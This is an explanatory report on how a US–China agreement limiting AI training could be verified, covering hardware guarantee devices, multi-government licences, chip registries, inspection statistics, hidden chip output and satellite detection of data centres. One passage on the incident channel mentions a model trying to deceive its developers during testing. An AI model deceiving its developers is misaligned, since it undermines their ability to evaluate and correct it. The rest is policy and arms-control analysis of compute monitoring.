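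The guarantee processor also needs a way to check that the AI chip is doing what its software claims. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests making the processor powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so that it could recalculate small samples. The paper's rough guesses for an acceptable extra cost are 1–2% in ordinary use, about 5% if regulations require the system, and up to 20% with high-level political support.

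How strong the enclosure must be depends on what the owner wants to prove. Verifying past work only requires that tampering leave marks an inspector can find, but guaranteeing that a chip won't break a rule in future requires an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker gets in. Ansari thinks visible evidence of tampering is the right standard for treaties, as it is for International Atomic Energy Agency seals, because no hardware can resist a determined state for ever. Petrie and Aarne found only four cryptographic devices on sale with the highest American rating for physical security, from IBM and Private Machines. None of them has to remove as much heat as an AI accelerator.

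### Could Ascends be retrofitted?

Because the guarantee processor is separate from the AI chip, someone other than the chip's designer could add it. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for it, since chips in a large training run constantly exchange data through the card. Amazon already substitutes its own network cards in some Nvidia systems.

This would be harder with Huawei's chips. The Ascend 910 has network ports built into the processor itself, so there may be no separate card to replace. A retrofit would have to go elsewhere in the server, where it might monitor less of the traffic, or Huawei would have to help. A separate device still has an advantage for an inspector who doesn't trust Huawei, because its design can be public even if the Ascend's remains secret.

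Publishing designs can reduce distrust. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish the designs of small security processors, which experts from both sides could examine and compare with detailed scans of finished chips. But Aarne and Petrie think suspicious governments may still fear a subtle weakness that nobody notices. Designing the device together would help, because each side could demand a reason for every choice. Aarne and Petrie think joint design matters most for the enclosure, since researchers have better methods for proving that software and logic are correct than for proving that an enclosure is hard to open.

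If the two sides couldn't work together even on that, each could supply its own guarantee processor. Every device would contain one from each bloc, and both would have to give the same answer, so a false report would require compromising both. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the cost from 5% to 10% of the device's price. The two blocs would still have to agree on an enclosure, perhaps by putting one side's inside the other's.

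Using two processors makes false reports harder but sabotage easier. If the device shuts down whenever the processors disagree, either government could disable the other's chips by building a processor that disagreed on command. Devices that only report would be less vulnerable to this sabotage, since a disagreement would trigger an investigation while the chips kept running.

### Licences that several governments sign

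Under ordinary usage licensing, one authority can let a chip's licence expire. FlexHEG devices could instead require signatures from several governments, so that no single government could do this. Petrie and colleagues describe versions that need signatures from any, most or all members of a group.

If a licence needs *k* signatures out of *n*, governments can block it only if at least *n* − *k* + 1 of them refuse. For a group of China and four coalition members, the choices are:

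| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop a chip | Can China keep its chips running alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | Yes |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | No |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | No |

If one signature is enough, China can license its own chips on its own, so the licence does not restrain it. If three are needed, three coalition members can switch off Chinese chips without China's agreement. If all five are needed, China can also switch off everyone else's. No choice of *k* both restrains China and protects it from the other four, so China would probably accept only the five-signature version, which gives it an equal power to stop American chips.

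Aarne and Petrie propose softening this by treating new rules and existing ones differently. Every approving government would have to sign any change to the rules, but a majority could extend the current version, which would otherwise expire after perhaps three months. A single government could then neither impose a rule on the others nor stop all the chips by refusing to sign. Devices might also be permanently allowed to run in small clusters or run approved models, even without a licence.

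A government with a veto over changes could secretly find a way round the rules, then refuse to sign the update that fixed the flaw, while everyone else's chips still obeyed. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this possibility alone might make binding rules unacceptable to major states. They think an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable, because if one side was caught cheating, the other could stop complying at once.

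Neither arrangement stops a country with its own chip factories from leaving. It can go back to making chips without the mechanism, and if its stock of computing power doubles every year, those chips would make up 29% of the stock after six months and half after a year. A mechanism on the main die would delay the switch, since Huawei would need a new version of the chip and about eight months to turn blank wafers into finished Ascends. Separate devices would be the quickest retrofits to add to Ascends, but Huawei could leave them off the next server it assembled.

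### How long it would take

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027. They divided the work into an enclosure, a guarantee processor, software to record what the chips do, and software to check those records. Their estimates for the four parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, at a cost of $10 million to $100 million, excluding the work of combining and deploying them.

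Progress has been slower than that. The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures a chip's power use in fine detail, which could help reveal what kind of work the chip is doing. But it is far from a complete sealed device. According to Ansari, as of April 2026 there was still no working prototype of an on-chip meter, and nobody had published how much a guarantee processor would slow a chip by handling all its traffic. Large-scale deployment by 2027 now looks very unlikely.

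If serious work began in January 2027, Petrie and Aarne's estimates suggest that a firmware update or retrofit that proved easy to integrate could arrive between 2029 and early 2031. If chip designers had to build the mechanisms into new products, that would take one to four years, and older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, until sometime between late 2030 and late 2034. The estimate for older chips is based on Nvidia's rapid growth. Huawei's older chips might stay important for longer because its output is growing more slowly.

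These dates also depend on the designer cooperating from the start. For Ascends, the two governments would first have to agree on who could examine the design, who would hold the keys and which factories inspectors could enter.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have only begun to talk. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange was due by November. The terms reported in September do not commit either side to put a mechanism on its chips, show the other a chip design or admit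 inspectors to a factory.

Both governments could still use such mechanisms on a small scale in the incident channel. Aarne and Petrie point out that if one country reported that a model had tried to deceive its developers during testing, its rival might suspect a trick to slow it down. A record signed by hardware that both sides trusted would make the report more believable. The same hardware could run agreed tests on a finished model without showing either side the other's secrets. This would take only a small number of jointly designed machines, and Huawei could keep making its other chips as it does now.

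## What does a chip count miss when one producer is not counted?

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would want proof that the other was keeping to the limit. Proposals for such agreements mostly rely on chip accounting, in which the parties list every AI chip from production onwards and then show what the chips have been doing. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of where the chips are. On-chip mechanisms make the accounting easier, but inspectors who can enter data centres could do much of it without them. The inspectors would still need a complete list of chips, and they couldn't be sure they had one if even a single chip producer kept them out.

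### From the factory to the chip-hours

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out a detailed version of the procedure. (Chinchilla is a language model made by DeepMind.) Scher and Thiergart later developed the idea for agreements between rival states. In outline it works like this:

1. An international body monitors every fab that can make AI chips and records how many come out. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen fabs in 2023 with fine enough production.
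2. Every firm that cuts, packages or transports the chips records receiving them and passing them on. If some disappear, the last recorded holder is responsible.
3. The unique number of each finished chip goes into a directory with the owner's name, and the owner reports any resale or breakage.
4. Inspectors draw numbers at random from the directory and check that the owner still has those chips.
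5. The owner explains how the chips spent their time and shows that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

The last step is measured in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Suppose an owner has 10,000 H100s, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. In 90 days the chips could perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a treaty forbade training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, the owner would have to account for at least 87% of the chips' time. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the share would be nearly 99%.

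To check those explanations, Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware save a fingerprint, at random moments, of the part of the model held in its memory. The owner keeps a record of each training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. If inspectors find a fingerprint, the owner has to produce the record of the run it came from. The inspectors then repeat short stretches of that run, on computers that both sides trust, to see whether the record is genuine. Shavit acknowledged that nobody yet had a provably secure way to do this, and that researchers had already fooled an earlier method for a similar problem.

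Scher and Thiergart add methods that need no mechanism on the chip. For example, inspectors could confirm that each group of 128 chips has an outside connection fast enough for answering users' questions but too slow for the chips to usefully join a large training run. They also point out a loophole in accounting for computation. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵. A cheating owner could falsely claim such repetition and use the chip time for something else.

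Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than looking for secret data centres, for three reasons. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, so a government could hide one and might train a single model across twenty of them. Most data centres do no AI work, and some run classified networks that no government would open to foreigners. Fewer than 20 fabs make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors would have few places to watch.

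The third reason assumes that inspectors can get into all of those fabs. Shavit similarly assumes that governments would detect each new fab and that an international consortium could then require monitoring there. SMIC's fabs, which make Huawei's Ascend chips, are publicly known, but if China refused to admit inspectors, the procedure would fail at the first step for every chip made there.

### What random checks prove

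Inspectors don't have to check every chip in the directory. Suppose 1% of the listed chips are missing because their owners have secretly moved them. Each number drawn then has a 99% chance of leading to a chip that is where it should be, and the chance that *n* draws all do so is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% once *n* exceeds

ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.

So about 300 random checks will find at least one missing chip with 95% probability. The size of the directory hardly matters, because 1% of 10 million chips is as easy to detect as 1% of 100,000. But smaller gaps take far more work to find. This table assumes a directory of one million chips:

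| Chips missing | Share of the directory | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 29 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

One missing chip doesn't prove cheating, since chips break and clerks make mistakes, but it gives inspectors a reason to check a larger sample of the same owner's chips.

Shavit uses the same kind of calculation to find chips that took part in a forbidden training run. Inspectors need only one chip with an incriminating fingerprint, and the larger the run, the more chips carry one. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, and that inspectors want a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. With those assumptions, the number of inspections needed each year is roughly

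885 × *a* × *C* / *H*,

where *C* is the number of chips in the world, *a* is the FLOP each can perform in a day and *H* is the treaty's limit. For 20 million H100s, this gives about 1,500 inspections a year if the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, 150,000 if it is 10²⁵ and 1.5 million if it is 10²⁴. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year. The three limits would then need about 2, 150 and 1,500 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

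This result is encouraging for a high limit, but the guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the limit, because a chip is unlikely to save a fingerprint just after a run crosses it. The guarantee also requires logging firmware on every chip. If Huawei listed its Ascends but didn't install the firmware, an inspector who drew one could confirm its location but would learn nothing about what it had computed.

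A more serious problem is that drawing numbers from a directory tests only whether the listed chips exist, not whether every chip is listed. Inspectors could also choose a chip in a data centre and look up its number, which would expose undeclared chips that share a building with declared ones. But neither method would find an unlisted chip in a building the inspectors don't know about, even if they checked every number in the directory.

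In Shavit's system, inspectors use the count at the fab to find out how many chips are missing from the directory. If the fabs made 10 million chips and the directory lists 9.9 million, inspectors know that 100,000 are missing, even if they don't know where they are. If a producer keeps inspectors out, they have to compare the directory with an outside estimate of production, and they can't tell a small gap from an error in the estimate.

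### A producer that declares too few

Suppose a country has signed a treaty and reports its chip production, but does not let inspectors into its fabs. It makes 1,000,000 AI chips a year, each half as fast as an H100. Foreign analysts estimate its output to within 25%, so their figure could be from 750,000 to 1,250,000. The country declares 800,000 chips. This is consistent with the analysts' estimates, so the 200,000 undeclared chips raise no alarm.

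The 200,000 undeclared chips are equivalent to 100,000 H100s. Suppose that each H100-equivalent can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that training achieves 35% of this speed. In 90 days the hidden chips could perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That is nearly 900 times the 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP that Shavit lists for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The total uses Shavit's rounded H100 speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for calculations with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives 1.979 × 10¹⁵ for 8-bit numbers, so a developer who could train entirely in 8-bit would get about twice as much computation from the same chips.

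Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid training that uses more than a set total amount of computation. Scher and colleagues put the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP and Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10²⁵. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both put it at 10²⁷. The table shows how the hidden chips would affect each limit, and how many undeclared chips the country would need to reach it in 90 days.

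| Proposal | Limit (FLOP) | Hidden run compared with the limit | Undeclared chips needed | Share of yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 272 times | about 735 | 0.07% |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 27 times | about 7,350 | 0.7% |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 27% | about 735,000 | 73% |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 27% | about 735,000 | 73% |

The hidden chips can easily exceed the two lower limits, but not the two limits of 10²⁷ within 90 days. To enforce the limit of 10²⁴ by comparing declarations with estimates, analysts would have to know a foreign factory's output to within less than a tenth of a percent. An estimate accurate to within 25% is useless for that but fairly good for enforcing the limits of 10²⁷.

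The hidden chips could still exceed the higher limits. They would pass 10²⁷ FLOP if they worked on one model for about 11 months. A country that hid 200,000 chips every year would have the equivalent of 400,000 H100s after four years, enough to pass that limit in 90 days. Analysts could easily miss this buildup. If they misjudge how many working chips a factory gets from each wafer, they will probably make the same mistake every year, so their errors won't cancel out.

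The two proposals with the highest limits have other rules that the hidden chips would break. Both require a licence for training above 10²⁵ FLOP. Both also limit processing speed, at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second for Miotti and colleagues and 10²⁰ for Aguirre. If the country connected all the hidden chips, they would run at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is ten times the first limit and equal to the second. A hidden cluster could therefore break a speed limit while staying under a total limit of 10²⁷ FLOP for months, but the speed limit can be enforced only if somebody finds the cluster.

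Stricter checks on the declared chips would not help much. Suppose the country has declared chips equivalent to 1.8 million H100s and hidden the equivalent of about 100,000 more. If inspectors can account for 99% of the declared chip-hours, the remaining 1% equals 18,000 H100s, and the total they cannot account for is about 118,000. Raising the explained share to 99.9% would reduce that total only to about 102,000.

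### Are outside estimates good to 25%?

Estimates for some American chips have been much worse. Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million in March 2026, after it began using figures that Amazon had disclosed, according to the *Changelog* (2026) for its chip sales data. If Amazon had been a treaty party in February and had honestly declared 1.4 million chips, verifiers relying on Epoch's estimate would have thought it was hiding 44% of its output.

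Verifiers therefore have to choose between missing cheating and accusing honest producers. If they ignored gaps of up to 44%, the country in the example could hide 440,000 chips a year, and those chips could pass 10²⁷ FLOP in about five months. If they investigated every gap above 10%, they would often be investigating gaps caused by their own mistakes.

Even a correct chip count can understate computing power. In January 2026 Epoch revised its model of Google's TPUs, mainly because it now thought that Google had moved to newer generations sooner. The revision raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and its estimate of their computing power by 36%. A producer could hide computing power by declaring the right number of chips but describing some of them as an older, slower model. Inspectors would discover this if they drew one of the mislabelled chips and tested it, so mislabelling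 is riskier for the producer than leaving chips off the list.

Estimates for Huawei are probably less reliable than those for Amazon or Google, because no company disclosure is available to correct them. Published figures for its 2025 Ascend output differ by a factor of four. Because Epoch's estimates are public, a government could declare a number just within the margin of error, so verifiers would do better to keep their own estimates secret. Shavit recommends similar secrecy about methods of checking training records, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency doesn't disclose all its ways of detecting nuclear activity.

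The cases so far assume that the producer's government has signed the treaty and made some declaration. If it stayed out, all of its chips would be uncounted. Under the same assumptions as before, Huawei's estimated 880,000 H100-equivalents for 2026 could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, which would exceed all four limits. A chip count could not show whether the government had taken over enough of these chips for a forbidden run.

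The coalition could then set the limit above what the uncounted chips can do, which would allow its own developers to train very large models, or it could set a low limit for itself and accept that it has no proof of what the outsider is doing. Shavit notes a similar effect from chips sold before any monitoring began, which set a minimum size for the training runs that the system can reliably detect. An outside producer would keep raising that minimum.

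### How much of today's stock can anyone trace?

No treaty directory exists yet, but Epoch's data give a rough idea of how complete a first attempt would be. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them. They divide the other 4.5 million into 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million with other owners, some known and some not. They expect investigators could trace much of this too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, though that figure is a rough judgement rather than a calculation.

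Their totals are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The traced part is also consistent with this unit. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, and 71% of 20.2 million is 14.3 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives about 0.55 million for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and 0.85 million for CoreWeave, a large neocloud, which brings the sum to 15.7 million.

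CoreWeave has 0.85 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity but only about 520,000 GPUs. If a treaty used the H100-equivalent figure as a chip count, inspectors would look for more than 300,000 chips that don't exist.

"Traced" also means much less here than it would in a treaty. Epoch doesn't have serial numbers. It starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. This shows roughly who paid for the chips, but not where any particular chip is.

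Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts the untraced chips under "Other", a category for every owner except those five companies, CoreWeave, xAI and Chinese customers. Epoch thinks that neoclouds, of which there are dozens, may own most of the Nvidia chips in that group. Others belong to national AI projects in countries such as Canada, France and Singapore, and Tesla has said that it has the equivalent of 120,000 H100s for training. These buyers are not hiding, and a treaty body that could see Nvidia's sales records would probably identify many of them quickly, although Nvidia often sells through server makers and may not know every final owner.

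Two changes to Epoch's data in April 2026 affect these numbers. The first corrected an error. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for its ownership data, Epoch had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from "Other", which inflated both that category and the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents. If Koopmanschap and Barten took their figures before the correction, their figure for chips with other owners falls from 3.36 million to about 2.4 million. The error was about as large as the number of chips they think is unaccounted for.

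Epoch AI also added an estimate of Nvidia chips smuggled into China, which its *Geopolitics of AI* puts at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch assumes that none of these came from the largest customers, and that most went through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies. Most would therefore have been counted under "Other" before Epoch added the estimate. Including the smuggled chips raises China's total from 1.12 million to nearly 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Chip accounting handles this kind of gap well, since the fabs that make Nvidia's chips could record every one, and the last registered owner would have to explain where a missing chip went.

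None of the chips made by Huawei, the outside producer, count as traced to a particular owner. Epoch AI has found no evidence of significant sales abroad, so it assigns them all to Chinese customers as one group and doesn't divide them between companies. The 20.2 million total leaves out chips from other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, because Epoch AI tracks only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It also leaves out chips that Nvidia has made but not yet delivered, which a treaty would have to count. Nvidia's inventory of all hardware was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

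If the coalition registered all its new chips at the factory, the 4.5 million that Epoch couldn't trace would be only about 8% of the world's stock by the end of 2026, because the world will add an estimated 36 million H100-equivalents this year. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip goes into monitored facilities, investigators need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins.

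If one producer stays outside the scheme, those counting chips would have to keep searching for uncounted ones. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 alone is nearly as large as the million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think are unaccounted for from all previous years.

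## Can inspections and intelligence cover chips without mechanisms?

Inspectors can count and monitor chips that carry no mechanism if they have permission to enter the factories and data centres. Nearly all of Huawei's Ascend chips are in China, so inspectors would mainly need Beijing's permission. Methods that need no permission, such as satellite imaging, can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are computing.

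| Method | What it can show | Must the state where it is used agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors in fabs and packaging plants | How many chips the factories make | Yes |
| Sales records for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | The most chips that could contain that memory | Only the memory maker's state |
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Whether declared chips are still there | Yes |
| Network and power sensors beside the chips | Roughly what the chips are doing | Yes |
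| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | Yes, to get the utility's records |
| Aircraft and drones | Buildings and cooling equipment in fine detail | Yes, unless the flights are secret |
| Satellites | Large buildings and their cooling equipment | No |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever an insider knows | Partly |
| National intelligence | Anything agents or intercepts can reach | No |

Inspections need the consent of the state where the chips are located, which may not be the state where they were made. If a company ran Ascend chips in Malaysia, Malaysia could admit inspectors without asking China. If China refused inspections of sites on its own territory, the coalition would have to rely on satellites, intelligence, foreign memory makers' records and any insiders willing to talk.

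### Counting chips at the factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let American and Soviet inspectors monitor certain former missile plants for thirteen years. They could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to carry a missile. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites this example. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that would halt the development of AI far more capable than people. A chip's outside shows much less about its purpose than a missile's does, so the draft would have inspectors follow production from the fab through testing and packaging to the finished server.

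Inspectors would need to do more than count wafers, because some of the dies on each wafer don't work. Suppose a fab processes 1,000 wafers with 60 dies on each and tells inspectors that 40% of the dies work. It would declare 24,000 good dies. If the true figure were 50%, it would have 30,000 and could divert the other 6,000 by reporting them as scrap. Inspectors therefore also have to watch the testing. The draft treaty makes this cheating harder by counting every broken AI chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.

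Counts of memory and packaging provide a cross-check, because a factory that hides finished accelerators also has to account for both. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could recognise AI chips by their large amounts of HBM and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Epoch AI expects about half of Huawei's 2026 output to use ordinary memory, so a test based on HBM would miss those chips.

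Foreign HBM is the one part of Huawei's supply chain that others can count without China's help. South Korean and American memory makers know how many stacks they have sold, and that number limits how many Ascends can use them. But by Epoch AI's estimates, only about a third of this year's Ascends contain foreign HBM, and that share will fall as the stockpile runs out.

Finding chip factories is a smaller problem than finding out what they make. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret fab for frontier AI chips, because such plants are too large and complex to hide. Satellites can photograph SMIC's fabs, but the images don't show how many wafers are for Ascend chips and how many are for phones.

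### Monitoring chips in a data centre

Once inspectors are inside a data centre, they can do much of their work on any maker's chips. They can count the chips, install seals and cameras, and return to check that nothing has moved. Scher and Thiergart think that governments could begin such visits immediately. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material in a similar way, using more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

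Finding out what the chips are computing is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of device that could do this from outside the chip. A network tap records a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and analysts check whether the sample fits the work the owner has declared. An analog sensor measures a physical quantity, such as power use or temperature. Undeclared work might make the declared job appear to run too slowly, or make the chips use more power than that job needs.

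Inspectors could add some versions of both devices to existing chips. But the best taps would have to read the links between individual accelerators, and the hardware for those links is often proprietary or packaged with the chip, as it is with the Ascend 910. Tapping that chip's links would probably require Huawei's help. If the owner encrypted the traffic, inspectors would also need the key.

Power sensors depend less on the chipmaker, but they are less precise. If they could account for the use of 100,000 H100s only to within 5%, the owner could hide the work of 5,000 H100s. Under the earlier assumptions about speed, that is about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, which is about 14 times the draft treaty's limit on a training run but little more than 1% of the highest limit proposed elsewhere. Baker and colleagues therefore expect these sensors to suit agreements that can tolerate a small fraction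 of undeclared use.

Software can also use such measurements to classify the work. Ansari reports that classifiers using signals such as power use and network traffic recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The computing centres were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the method against an owner who disguises the work.

Inspectors who repeat part of a declared training run, as Shavit proposes, would ideally use the same kind of chip, but a Huawei chip might contain a hidden function that makes a false result look genuine. Baker and colleagues suggest having the owner convert the code to run on chips the inspectors trust, and comparing the run with the predictions of a model of the Huawei chip. Inspectors could also simulate the chip in software, but one expert Baker and colleagues interviewed put the overhead at about 10,000 times, so this would work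 only for tiny samples.

### Six layers that need the same permission

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four claims that an inspector has to check:

1. The owner has truthfully declared what the chips did.
2. The declared work obeys the rules.
3. The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
4. No large group of chips is missing from the declarations.

They then describe six "layers" of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, analog sensors and the accompanying analysis, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully built, could in principle check all four claims. The layers also protect each other. For example, if a government orders engineers to tamper with a network tap, any of them could reveal the order.

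A cheat will target the claim that inspectors check least well, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. When a producer stays outside the scheme, the weakest check is the one for missing chips, because taps and sensors can't monitor a chip that inspectors haven't found. To detect missing chips, the technical layers rely on tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, and the producer's government can prevent that tracking.

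Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent. That is fair for technical failures, but most of the layers need the inspected state's permission. Suppose each of the six has a 40% chance of exposing a hidden programme, independently of the others. Together they would expose it with probability 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%. A state that keeps inspectors out removes the on-chip features, taps, sensors and interviews at once. If only national intelligence still worked, the chance would fall to 40%. These percentages are invented, but other plausible numbers would show a similar drop.

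Whistleblowing depends partly on the host country's cooperation. Anyone can contact a foreign embassy without it, but regular private meetings with inspectors and protection against retaliation require it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

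The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know. The published contributor lists for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini name 287, 529 and 1,254 people. If 300 people knew about a secret project and each had a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be about 78%. With 50 people it would be 22%. A government could pick a small group and watch them closely. It will also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering. But an Ascend programme also involves staff at the fab, the packaging plant and the data centre.

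### What satellites and electricity records can find

Cooling equipment is the main clue that a building is a data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and can fit into roughly 2,000 square metres. It would probably have cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual.

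The last column of this table shows how hard Scher and colleagues think each size would be to find. The other details are from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Typical cooling | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | Very large plant | Easy |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Unclear |
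| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units beside a shipping container | Perhaps quite difficult |

Only one empirical test supports the 10,000-chip limit. It used a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 for recognising data centres in satellite images. The classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of those four was a small university cluster.

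This is weak evidence for a sharp limit at 10 MW. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, and even a method that finds half of all small sites would miss four out of four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The main reason to expect detection to drop somewhere near 10 MW is the cooling equipment. Satellites detect heat and buildings rather than computation, so as chips do more calculations per watt, more computing power will fit into a site too small to notice.

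Investigators searching for data centres also have to rule out other buildings that the search flags. If a country had 100,000 buildings of a plausible size and the method wrongly flagged 1% of them, investigators would have 1,000 false leads. Even the data centres they find may have nothing to do with AI. There are an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in the world, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some of which use up to 500 MW.

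Electricity records have the same weakness. A data centre uses a lot of power day and night, but so do smelters and chemical plants. Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Training can also use very little power by industrial standards. Training the BLOOM language model took about 3,600 kWh a day, an average of 150 kW, which would not stand out among millions of mid-sized commercial customers. A government that wanted to hide a site could also generate its power off the grid.

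Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The builder could put the site underground or underwater, but would need specialised contractors, who might talk. Sensors for vibration, sound and electromagnetic signals can help detect underground sites, but investigators must already suspect the location because the sensors have to be nearby.

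All of these methods are meant to find hidden sites, but a producer outside the scheme may not need to hide. The press has reported DeepSeek's planned cluster in Inner Mongolia, and its construction could be followed by satellite. If China has signed nothing, the cluster breaks no agreement. Foreign governments would still not know whether its chips were answering users' questions, as DeepSeek intends, or training a new model.

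### Training spread over many small sites

A large training run usually takes place in one data centre because the chips constantly exchange results. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes, so the connections between sites can be slower. Scher and Thiergart expect that a government cheating on a treaty would use such methods even if they were less efficient, and that inspectors might therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres.

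Suppose a government splits 100,000 H100s among twenty sites of 5,000. At about 1 kW per chip, each site would draw about 5 MW, which is below the level where Clymer's classifier worked. But if investigators had a 90% chance of finding the single large site, splitting it would make them less likely to find at least one site only if each small site had less than about an 11% chance of discovery, because 1 − 0.89²⁰ is about 90%. This assumes that the discoveries are independent, which overstates the investigators' chances if the sites look alike, because a method that misses one will probably miss the rest.

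Splitting a training run between sites also sends some of its traffic over the lines connecting them. In a single cluster that traffic stays inside the building, where foreign intelligence can't see it. An agency watching the lines might notice two unremarkable buildings exchanging large amounts of data at regular intervals, even if it couldn't read the data.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require members to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, a much lower limit than satellites can enforce. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the earlier assumptions, though, 23 such clusters could reach it together in 90 days if splitting the work caused no slowdown. The draft forbids networking small clusters for this purpose, but satellites can't detect violations because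 16 H100s fit in an ordinary room.

The sites that investigators need to find also get smaller over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a job that needs 10,000 H100s today would need 1,000 in about two years, and a site that is probably visible now might no longer be. Their draft would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. That would be hard to police because about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, Scher reports, came from work that used less computing power than eight H100s provide.

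### The nuclear precedent

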